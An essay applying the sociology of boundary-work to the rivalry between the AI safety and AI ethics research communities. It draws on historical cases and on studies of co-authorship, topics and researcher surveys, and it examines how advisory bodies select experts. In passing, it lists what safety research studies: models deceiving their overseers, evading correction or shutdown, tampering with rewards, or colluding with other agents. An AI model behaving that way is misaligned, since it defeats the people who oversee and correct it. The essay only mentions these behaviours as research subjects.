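# Boundary-work between AI safety and AI ethics and its effect on advisory bodies

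## What boundary-work is and how expert advice gains legitimacy

Boundary-work, a term from the sociology of science, means describing one's own field and its rivals in ways that win one's own field authority, resources or autonomy. A chemist who tells a minister that chemistry rests on experiment and alchemy on wishful thinking is doing boundary-work, even if the claim is true. The term also fits a newer dispute between two groups of researchers who study the harms that artificial intelligence can do. They disagree about which harms matter most, and both want governments to take their advice.

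"AI safety" can mean all research and policy work on preventing harm from AI, but the name mostly refers to a narrower community that uses it for its own work. Its members worry about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend (misalignment), that people can no longer correct or switch off, or that could help someone kill on a large scale. They test whether a model will deceive the people overseeing it and whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, and they design ways to monitor and restrain models. Much of the harm they fear has not happened yet, so they argue from experiments on current models, theory and forecasts.

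The other group calls its work AI ethics, meaning research and policy work on the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. Its members might measure whether face-recognition software misidentifies some groups of people more often than others, ask who can appeal when an algorithm stops a welfare payment, or document the pay of the workers who label training data. Both names are imprecise, and many people do both kinds of work. Researchers can measure how far apart the groups are by looking at who cites whom and who writes with whom.

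Part of the dispute is about framing, which means stating a problem in a way that determines which harms count, what evidence matters and who is competent to judge. A machine-learning engineer looks like the obvious expert if the problem with AI is the risk that very capable systems escape human control, but a sociologist or civil rights lawyer has a stronger claim to expertise if the problem is that police forces and landlords use unreliable software on people who cannot contest it.

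Governments hear these claims through several kinds of body. An advisory panel is appointed by a government or an international organisation to give expert judgement, but it cannot make law. A safety institute is a government unit that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. A standards committee drafts technical specifications, which can become legally binding when a law refers to them. Each has a remit, a written task that sets the questions it may answer. Sociologists developed the concepts for studying such bodies before the AI dispute, through research on Victorian lectures, phrenology and pesticide regulation. Advice on recombinant DNA and climate change later raised similar difficulties.

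### Three cases of drawing the line

Philosophers long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to the norms of scientific life, such as sharing results and organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought the search had failed. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Thomas Gieryn (1983) found it ironic that other people still drew the line every day. Schools taught chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funded physicists but no psychics. He asked how scientists draw the line in public and what they gain by it. Central to his definition of boundary-work is that scientists choose which characteristics to attribute to science. They attribute these to its practitioners, methods, stock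 of knowledge, values or organisation in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity.

His fullest example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few paid posts and poor laboratories. Tyndall faced two obstacles. The churches had authority over how people explained nature and used their influence over education to keep science out of the curriculum. Engineers had given Britain steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done so without help from science.

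Tyndall described science as useful, empirical, sceptical and objective when he contrasted it with religion. He accepted that religion might console people, but said it rested on unseen forces that nobody could verify. Clergymen had credited the Prince of Wales's recovery from typhoid in 1871 to the nation's prayers. Tyndall backed a proposal to direct national prayer at one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. The proposal caused a furious argument, but nobody ran the experiment.

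To distinguish science from engineering, Tyndall gave it other traits, some of which contradict the earlier set. He now described science as theoretical because it went behind the observed facts to their hidden causes. A brewer, for example, knew from experience how to make good beer but could not explain why a batch went sour. Tyndall also said that engineers wanted money, whereas scientists wanted knowledge, which needed no more practical justification than Homer's *Iliad*, though elsewhere he promoted science for its usefulness. Gieryn offers two reasons for this. If inventions were the only justification for science, the prime minister, Gladstone, could answer, as he often did, that the industrialists who stood to profit should fund it. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were also more likely to make room for a discipline of the mind than for a way of getting rich.

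Gieryn thinks Tyndall's rhetoric helped increase public spending on civil research, which had reached £2 million, or 3.6 per cent of all civil expenditure, by 1914. The connection is loose, since Tyndall had by then been dead for two decades. In the one episode where he held an official advisory post, he advised the Board of Trade from 1866 on how to light Britain's lighthouses. He argued that the Board's engineers had closed their minds to new research, but the Board sided with them, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

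The second case comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, where both parties claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that the bumps on a skull reveal their size. The public accepted George Combe, the city's most outspoken phrenologist, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. Anatomists at the medical school and their allies tried to discredit him as one. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found that it was larger in women. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, for which exact measurements were irrelevant.

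They also argued over who was qualified to judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. Combe answered that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and he told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. The anatomists won. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let him form a section. Physiological psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a colleague. A similar question arises in AI advice, about whether someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit counts as an expert on algorithms.

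Gieryn's last case is a National Academy of Sciences panel. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was relying on American research. That August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. The Academy set up the panel, with members from science, industry and government, to examine how much open scientific communication was harming national security. The panel separated university research, which produces knowledge, from the applications that other people make of it. It found that the Soviets were getting their technology mainly through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, and concluded that the government should not restrict university research. But the panel also argued that American technological leadership depended on university research, and it hinted that federal funding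 was too low. This second argument blurred the distinction between basic and applied science that the panel had used to oppose secrecy. The outcome was again uncertain. By February 1983 the administration had opened a high-level review of how to control the publication of sensitive but unclassified work, and Gieryn conceded that boundary-work does not always succeed.

He derived the goals that make boundary-work likely from these cases. Tyndall wanted expansion, which meant taking authority over areas that other professions held. The anatomists wanted a monopoly and got it by relabelling rivals inside the field as outsiders. The Academy's panel sought to protect autonomy by blaming people who were not researchers for the consequences of research.

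Gieryn also explained where the descriptions come from, combining two theories of ideology that sociologists held at the time. Followers of Talcott Parsons explained ideology by strain, the conflicting demands that people face in a social role. Followers of Marx and Karl Mannheim explained it by interest and treated ideas as weapons. For Gieryn, science really is both theoretical and empirical, pure and applied, open to anyone's checking and yet checkable only by experts. Those strains make several descriptions of science defensible, and interests determine which one a scientist uses on a given occasion. For this reason he refused to accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of bad faith, but he also thought it naive to forget that scientists struggle for power and money like everyone else.

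Researchers doing boundary-work in AI can draw on the field's own tensions, and can truthfully stress either side of them. A language model is both a piece of engineering and a product that changes how people work and what they read. Some of its harms are already happening, and others are expected.

Gieryn expected the concept of boundary-work to apply within science, which matters here because AI safety and AI ethics are both areas of research and neither is plainly "non-science". He wrote that the same style was "no doubt useful" for marking off disciplines, specialties or theoretical orientations within science, and he cited a history of biochemistry in support. This justifies trying the concept here, but he made the remark in his conclusion and did not work through such a case, though the Edinburgh dispute comes nearest.

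### Drawing the line while giving advice

Tyndall was mostly addressing the public. An adviser to a regulator has a harder task, because the agency wants to act, the law requires it to give reasons, and opponents will attack those reasons. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, extended the study of boundary-work to this setting. American regulators in the 1970s were trying to decide which chemicals cause cancer. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes how their opponents publicly exposed the weak assumptions in scientific claims, after which the regulators had to rebuild a plausible case. Scientists, officials and interest groups all used the words "science" and "policy" to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

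*Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) traces this process in detail at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency had a legal duty to act before anyone had proved that a chemical caused cancer in people. It therefore relied on animal tests and on assumptions about how tumours in rats translate into risks for humans. Under pressure from litigation, it wrote those assumptions down as "cancer principles". It listed seven for the pesticide DDT in 1972 and seventeen for the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane in 1975. By 1985 the White House science office had thirty-one. Writing the principles down made the agency's reasoning clearer and gave its critics more to attack.

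The agency treated the principles sometimes as policy and sometimes as science. When Velsicol, which made heptachlor and chlordane, asked it to send the principles to the National Academy of Sciences for peer review, the agency stressed their policy content. But in the proceedings to cancel the registrations of the same two pesticides, it asked the judge to accept the principles as facts. Scientists were inconsistent too. Norton Nelson, later a chairman of the agency's Science Advisory Board, told a House subcommittee in 1983 that guidelines written inside the government would lack scientific credibility. Moments later he praised a set written by an interagency group, and a congressman pointed out that this group was also a governmental body.

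In 1983 the National Research Council, the Academy's advisory arm, asked agencies to keep risk assessment (how dangerous something is) conceptually separate from risk management (what to do about it). In the same report, it acknowledged that assessment involves policy choices, such as how cautious to be when data run out, and recommended leaving both jobs with the same regulators. The distinction outlasted these qualifications. Officials and industry could use it, as Jasanoff (2005) observed in *Judgment Under Siege*, while the subtler practice had no theory behind it and fewer supporters.

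The agency's disputes over boundaries were also disputes over who would advise it, and officials with opposing politics both sought out sympathetic experts. In the late 1970s, members of its scientific advisory board criticised the evidence for a proposed ozone standard. The agency turned to a separate panel under Carl Shy, a scientist known to favour stricter controls, and argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter outside the board's jurisdiction. A few years later, under leadership that wanted less regulation, it defended its decision not to regulate formaldehyde by citing a "science court" made up mainly of industry experts and its own staff. In 1983, House investigators disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom agency staff had allegedly considered too pro-environment for the advisory board.

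Jasanoff generalized from such cases in her 1990 book, *The Fifth Branch*, which called science advisers a fifth branch of government and asked who should define good science when every scientific claim incorporates social factors. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she later wrote that the book's key insight was that advisers draw the line between science and policy as they give advice, rather than respecting one that already exists.

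Jasanoff describes a 1990 case in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked its Science Advisory Board to review a staff ranking of environmental problems. The board formed a committee of forty-five experts. Its co-chairs told the agency's head that the work was "more policy-oriented" than usual, and its report accepted that values would always influence such rankings. The magazine *Science* nevertheless reported the result under the headline "Counting on Science at EPA". Jasanoff concludes that the committee's independence lent the authority of science to a task that mixed science with policy.

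### The three bodies of expert legitimacy

Policymakers now ask experts questions that no discipline covers, and the experts rely more on judgement under uncertainty than on established fact. The public must then decide whose judgement to accept. In her 2005 essay, Jasanoff called this a three-body problem because legitimacy depends on the body of knowledge experts bring, the bodies of the experts themselves (their persons and character), and the advisory bodies through which they speak. She found that the United States, Britain and Germany each emphasise one of these and neglect the others.

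In the United States, the legitimacy of expert advice rests mainly on knowledge. Experts qualify through professional standing, officials defend decisions by calling them good science, and critics attack those decisions by alleging that politics has contaminated the science. Federal law also requires advisory committees to represent a balance of views, so the institution matters too. But the language of scientific purity dominates, and it can hide a transfer of power. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed compulsory peer review for important regulatory science, which would have covered some 200 or more draft documents a year. About two-thirds of the 187 written comments were critical. Jasanoff argued in her comment that regulatory science differs from research science and cannot simply borrow its review procedures. The office softened the plan in 2004 but kept its premise. In her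 reading, talk of scientific integrity hid a shift of control from the agencies to the White House.

In Britain, the legitimacy of expert advice depends mostly on the person giving it. The state looks for people who have shown good judgment and have a record of public service, and it trusts them to see what the public needs almost as much as to supply technical facts. But a small group of excellent people may share the same blind spot. Jasanoff's example is "mad cow" disease in the 1990s, when British experts misjudged a problem that was too complex for them. The government later put the cost to the public sector at £3.7 billion by the 2001–02 financial year.

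German committees get their authority from how the state chooses their members. Legislation often specifies the membership in detail so that the committee mirrors the interested parts of society, and each expert serves almost as an ambassador for a recognised field or viewpoint. Once every recognised viewpoint is represented, though, the committee has little reason to listen to outsiders.

Jasanoff thought that none of the three countries gave the wider public a systematic way to hold experts to account. Her descriptions of the countries are broad, two decades old and based largely on environmental and health regulation, so they are more useful as predictions about AI advice than as facts about it. If they hold, Americans will argue over AI appointments in terms of bias and sound science, the British will ask whether the right people have been appointed, and the Germans will ask whether all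 the relevant groups are represented.

### Organisations and objects that sit on the boundary

If advisers make the boundary between science and politics as they go, something has to keep it from shifting with every change of government. The political scientist David Guston proposed that boundary organisations do this. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three criteria for such an organisation: it involves people from both science and politics, along with professionals who mediate between them; it answers separately to each side; and it gives both sides the opportunity to create and use boundary objects.

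A boundary object is something that people in two different worlds can use for their own purposes without it losing its identity. The workshop's example is a patent. A scientist uses it to establish priority or make money, and a politician counts it as a sign that research funding is productive. Similarly, the researcher who ran a published safety test of an AI model could use it as a research result, and the minister who paid for it could use it as proof of oversight.

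Guston and colleagues examined, among other organisations, the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly to study the effects of vehicle emissions. The EPA asked the institute to redo research on carbon monoxide after an agency consultant's earlier work ran into trouble. Jasanoff reports that the new study, published in 1989, caused no political controversy. The case is encouraging, but the workshop's organisers said they were checking only whether the idea was plausible, and that testing would come later. Answering to both sides does not guarantee survival either. Politicians respected the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment for its neutrality, but a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending. The model may also fit international bodies less well. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed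 Policy Making* argues that the concept does not match how these bodies work, and that politics is more likely to colour the science than to be disciplined by it.

### From a framing to a policy

If the contest between AI safety and AI ethics changes what governments do, it has to act through a series of steps, and any of them can fail:

framing → remit → selection → evidence admitted → report → policy

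A framing becomes popular among officials, who write it into an advisory body's remit. The remit makes some people look qualified and others irrelevant, which affects whom the officials select as members. The members decide which evidence to admit and write a report based on it. A minister, regulator or legislature then acts on the report or ignores it.

*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) compares four American reviews in which some of these steps succeeded and others failed. In a later review of the ozone standard, after the initial dispute, the EPA stopped insisting that its advisers keep to science and let them discuss both the definition of an adverse health effect and the method of assessing risk. The advisers came to accept the agency's approach. The wider remit seems to have changed their advice, but the agency had also improved its methods in the meantime,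 and the two causes are hard to separate.

The agency's decision on Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, depended on which evidence its advisers would accept. Agency staff judged that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should be taken off the market promptly. The outside panel ruled that all the animal studies were too flawed to use for estimating the risk, and the agency felt it could only ask the manufacturer for new tests. Those tests apparently confirmed the danger. By then an environmental group had published its own alarming assessment, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar because of pressure from consumers, not the panel's advice.

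The Food and Drug Administration used expert advice in opposite ways in two cases. Its expert panel on sulfites, a group of food preservatives, at first recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and researchers, the panel called for a ban on some uses, such as on salad bars. The agency imposed the ban, which met little protest. For the sweetener aspartame, the agency set up a board of three scientists to hear evidence and kept the board's fact-finding strictly apart from the regulatory decision. The board wanted more tests on whether aspartame causes brain tumours, but the agency approved the sweetener for certain uses without waiting for them.

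Jasanoff concluded from these cases that negotiation produces more acceptable advice than courtroom-style confrontation. Four cases cannot establish that, and "acceptable" here means that people went along with the decision, as they might with a bad one. She preferred that officials choose members informally, selecting experts with a range of scientific and philosophical positions. She admitted that this depends heavily on the officials' integrity.

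The order of the steps matters because a government that has already settled on a policy can write a narrow remit and appoint experts who will agree with it. In that case, the policy determined the framing. The alleged hit list looks like an example. A scandal or a change of government might also shift both the framing and the policy, with the advisory body doing very little. Stronger evidence that the framing influenced policy would be a remit that predates the policy it appears to have produced, members whose selection follows from the remit's wording, or a law that adopts a panel's categories after officials had drafted something else. The use of a framing's vocabulary in a speech is weaker evidence, since politicians borrow words freely.

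Even complete evidence of boundary-work would not settle who is right about AI, because people with good arguments also compete for authority. The Edinburgh anatomists who opposed phrenology had reputations and posts to protect, but they were also right that the bumps on a skull do not reveal a person's character.

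## How far apart AI safety and AI ethics are as research fields

The choice of "safety" or "ethics" in an advisory panel's remit could decide who gets invited if researchers in the two fields train, publish and raise money separately. It would matter little if most AI safety researchers also worked on fairness and accountability, because officials could then appoint much the same panel under either word. Several teams have tried to measure the distance between the groups, and they report a deep split. But some of their most striking figures are close to what chance, or the way they chose their papers, would produce anyway.

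### Separate beginnings

AI safety grew up largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and many of today's leading safety researchers say his writing drew them in. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a few established academics, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, later brought the subject to mainstream machine-learning researchers. Even so, David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought it "very fringe".

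*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that AI safety still had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the big machine-learning conferences. Safety researchers put much of their work on preprint servers, where papers appear before peer review, and on LessWrong, a web forum. Many of them expect superhuman AI within years, which gives them a reason to hurry. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give three reasons for not publishing in the usual venues, one of which was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

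Publishing this way is fast but may mean less outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. This estimate is weak because it rests on ten papers and a single coder, and the true share of alignment papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

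Many safety non-profits depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. One such donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, though Transformer criticised how close-knit the field is.

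AI ethics came out of older academic work on technology and society. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) links its rise to the point when organisations put AI systems to use and the harms became visible. The field gained two conferences in 2018: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). At FAccT that year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, which compared the accuracy of commercial gender-classification software across sex and skin colour.

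### How the safety community holds together

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four sites where its members build that community: web forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers; forecasts of when dangerous systems might arrive; research papers, which turn worry about those systems into technical problems; and prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community considers important.

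Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company while reading the community's papers in her spare time. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the community's ideas keep reaching public debate because people like her end up in companies, universities and policy organisations. The ideas outlasted the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable arm had funded much of this work in 2022.

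The study's qualitative method is better suited to examining how a community reproduces itself than how separate it is. Ahmed and her colleagues went to the places where committed members gather, so they were likely to find cohesion. An engineer who tests driverless cars and never reads the forums does safety research in the ordinary sense but falls outside the community they describe. Ahmed and her colleagues also deliberately left out AI ethics, so the study cannot be used to judge whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that nobody has mapped the ethics community in the same way, and its funding in particular is harder to describe.

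### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship across both fields. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, which were mostly on machine learning or language processing but also included FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or one of 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".

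The keywords matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the lists caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. They therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the remaining titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a sample of 120 of the model's decisions, 109 matched one human annotator's and 113 matched the other's.

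Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. They counted the 2,874 papers with only safety words as pure safety, the 2,959 with only ethics words as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They scored each author the same way, across all of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, with a tie between any two who had written together. Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of the ties join people on the same side.

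Some ties would do that even if people picked co-authors at random. The share to expect by chance is the sum of the squares of the groups' sizes. Of the 4,564 authors, 27 per cent are pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed, so with three groups chance alone gives

0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² ≈ 0.38

With two groups of roughly equal size, it gives about 0.50. The right comparison therefore depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated the mixed authors, who are the majority. They do not explain this.

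Their other figures settle most of the question. They report that 73.5 per cent of ties involving a safety researcher are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent for ethics is 68.2 per cent. For every tie between the two fields, there are then 73.5/26.5 = 2.77 ties within safety and 68.2/31.8 = 2.14 within ethics. Ties within a field therefore make up 4.92 of every 5.92, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the published total. This fits a count with two groups and rules out a third.

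Roytburg and Miller cannot have dropped the mixed authors, because that would have removed every tie between the two fields. Pure safety authors have no papers with ethics keywords, and pure ethics authors have none with safety keywords, so the two groups cannot have written a paper together. Most likely, Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the field whose keywords dominated.

The 83 per cent of ties that fall within one field should therefore be compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from random mixing. Researchers still tend strongly to stay within their own field, about two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation. But Roytburg and Miller describe these as ties between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which cannot be right when half the authors in the network have used both vocabularies.

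The method also inflates the 83 per cent figure. A shared paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so if two co-authors have only two papers each, half of each author's label comes from the same paper. A paper with ten authors creates 45 ties, so a few large teams can dominate the count. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling also removes the resemblance that a shared paper creates. Labelling each pair of co-authors by the papers they did not share would have been better.

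By contrast, the 51 per cent share of mixed authors probably overestimates how many researchers have worked on both sets of problems. The safety list contains everyday research words such as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions testing is counted as mixed. Researchers who write a lot also have more chances to use one of these words incidentally.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people provide most of the links between the two fields. Their abstract, including in the version published in 2026, attributes more than 85 per cent of bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the matching figure in their results is for authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 88.1 per cent ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure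 was 86.4 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so the links across nearly any division of this network would seem to depend on the same few people.

The evidence that the links are fragile has the same weakness. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors carry 58 per cent of the paths between the fields. Removing the top 100 authors reduces this to zero, but it does so even when the field labels are shuffled.

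A further test counted how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller stress that 16.9 per cent is below the 21.5 per cent they would expect with random labels. Yet at five steps, a safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected than two ethics authors are. Safety researchers look like a dense group and ethics researchers like a scattered one, rather than two clearly separated camps. However, the conference sample may understate how closed safety research is because it omits preprints and forum posts by people who avoid conferences.

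### What they write about

People who never write together can still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety, and one of them assigned each paper up to three risks based on its title and abstract. The same person then repeated the process with the lists combined, so that an ethics paper could be assigned a safety risk and vice versa.

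Some problems appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Only ethics papers dealt much with people who cannot contest an automated decision, algorithms that manage workers, or data collected without consent. Safety papers were almost the only ones to discuss the risk that outsiders might tamper with an AI agent's reward signal, or that agents might repeatedly improve themselves or collude with one another. The fields' methods also differed, in that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, which safety researchers hardly ever do.

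The two fields also overlap substantially. Both study misleading benchmarks, poor documentation of training data, systems that fail when conditions change, malicious use and weak governance. Both want to explain how a model reaches its outputs, ethics researchers mainly so that someone can be held accountable when a system fails, and safety researchers so that they can prevent the failure. If an official asked both for advice on "transparency", each might give a sound answer but address a different question. On openly downloadable models, safety researchers concentrate on misuse, while ethics researchers treat the models as part of the problem of who is liable.

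Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the texts of the two sets of papers were each year. The texts have grown more similar, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. They caution that researchers' use of AI writing tools may account for some of the recent convergence.

Part of the difference they found comes from how they chose papers. The ethics set is everything that FAccT and AIES have published since 2018. The safety set combines the peer-reviewed work collected for their earlier *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A paper on racial bias at a general machine-learning conference may therefore appear in neither set, and a paper on superintelligence at AIES counts as ethics. Comparing two interdisciplinary conferences with a collection heavy in machine learning would show different vocabularies and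 methods even if the researchers agreed about risk. The overlap is more convincing because it appears despite this selection.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers can deal with the divide:

- **Radical confrontation** means trying to discredit the other side, for example by dismissing ethics researchers as people who deny what AI can do.
- **Disengagement** means refusing to take up the disagreement at all.
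- **Compartmentalised coexistence** means sharing conferences and committees while each side pursues its own agenda.
- **Critical bridging** means setting out the disagreements openly and working together on the problems that both sides recognise.

They think confrontation can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative, and coexistence lets people form a coalition without settling their differences. They favour bridging, but only for research problems, and leave open whether the communities or their moral outlooks could or should merge.

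To see how common each mode is, they had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score the full text of every available paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two. Disengagement accounted for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Of the other 163, 72 fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were more common in safety papers.

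The 95.4 per cent figure does not establish mutual hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field. Someone who writes about fairness metrics without discussing loss of control has not thereby refused to engage with AI safety.

The small number of confrontational papers suggests that most of the boundary-work between the fields takes place outside the research literature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places the debate on social media, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers between researchers. Tyndall similarly made his case for science in public lectures.

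### How researchers see the divide

In a study from August 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, grouping them by main area as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative. Of the 93 surveyed, 77 identified with more than one area. This shows a lot of crossing between disciplines, but not necessarily between safety and ethics, since someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities and also writes about regulating them could belong wholly to the safety community.

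The survey asked about four risks, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction. The groups largely agreed on how serious each one was. Governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did, which was the only clear disagreement about the risks themselves. One interviewee said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

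Researchers disagreed more sharply over evidence. Compared with sociotechnical researchers, technical researchers saw less advantage in interviews and experiments with people over benchmarks and simulations. They also collaborated least across disciplines. Money explains some of this. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Status also matters. A woman in a theoretical group avoided research with human participants because she expected colleagues to take it as a sign that she was not a real theorist.

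Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose annual conference is meant to bring the two fields together. Attendees are probably friendlier to the other field than most, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in research involving people. Even there, interviewees found the bridging between the fields superficial. One, a governance researcher, said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

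### One pool or two

A government looking for advisers can choose from many researchers who have worked with ideas from both AI safety and AI ethics. Even on a sceptical reading of the keyword counts, there are far more of them than the few dozen seats on a typical set of advisory bodies. Some specialists still cannot replace each other. An expert on the internal workings of neural networks cannot stand in for an expert on welfare appeals, or vice versa. The fields overlap further if safety research means any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, a conception that *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines, because that definition includes much of AI ethics.

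Officials can still end up with two separate pools of experts because of how they search. If they look for safety experts in the AI laboratories and for ethics experts in the proceedings of FAccT, they will get two lists with few names in common, for the same reason that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh got two distinct sets of papers. If they ask well-known researchers to recommend others, they will probably be referred to more safety researchers, because safety researchers have dense ties to one another. Safety organisations with full-time staff and secure funding may also find it easier to answer a call for advice at short notice. Bo and colleagues recommend that expert panels and advisory boards require a mix of disciplines and methods, and judging by the numbers, a government could probably find suitable people.

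## The arguments each side uses to claim or deny expertise

A government that wants AI safety experts has to decide who counts as one, and researchers in both fields have tried to get a definition that favours their own. Their arguments fit the three goals that Gieryn found behind boundary-work: expanding into areas that others claim, monopolising one's own area and protecting its autonomy. But most of these arguments also include a claim about AI whose truth doesn't depend on who benefits from it.

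### Competing for the word "safety"

By 2023 the word "safety" could attract a lot of money. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an international AI safety summit. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that AI safety's technical agenda could not answer the critical questions. They pointed out that AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products while claiming to invest heavily in safety research. They argued that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy, which would make experts on those subjects safety experts. They did not ask governments to fund ethics instead of safety.

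Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, did something similar during the British summit that November. She asked whether it is not "existential for her" when a woman's abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes this as a challenge to the summit's focus on humanity as a whole, because it raises the question of whose safety is at stake.

Some safety researchers have expanded in the other direction. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes extending safety work to the social systems in which people use AI. The best argument for this is technical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contains both, so someone who can find and filter one probably has skills that apply to the other. But deciding what counts as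 hateful takes different knowledge, and mistakes can harm people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic output have biased models against marginalised groups.

Some people concerned with existential risk oppose broadening the term "AI safety". In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Yudkowsky said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, thought people worried about deepfakes should just say "deepfakes". These are reasonable points about clarity, but Yudkowsky also guessed that bias researchers were broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts", and he gave no evidence of that motive beyond their scorn for extinction risk. Nelson replied that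 academics and company trust-and-safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that Britain was the one trying to narrow it.

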